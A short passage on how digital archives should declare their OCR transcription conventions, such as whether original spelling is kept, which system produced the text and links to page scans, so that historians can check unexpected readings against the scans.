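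An archive also has to tell readers what kind of text it is giving them. Li and colleagues would allow OCR software to normalise a text only under a declared convention. Following this, an archive could state whether its transcriptions keep the original spelling, name the system that produced them and link every page to its scan. A historian who finds an unexpected name would then know to check the scan before quoting the name.
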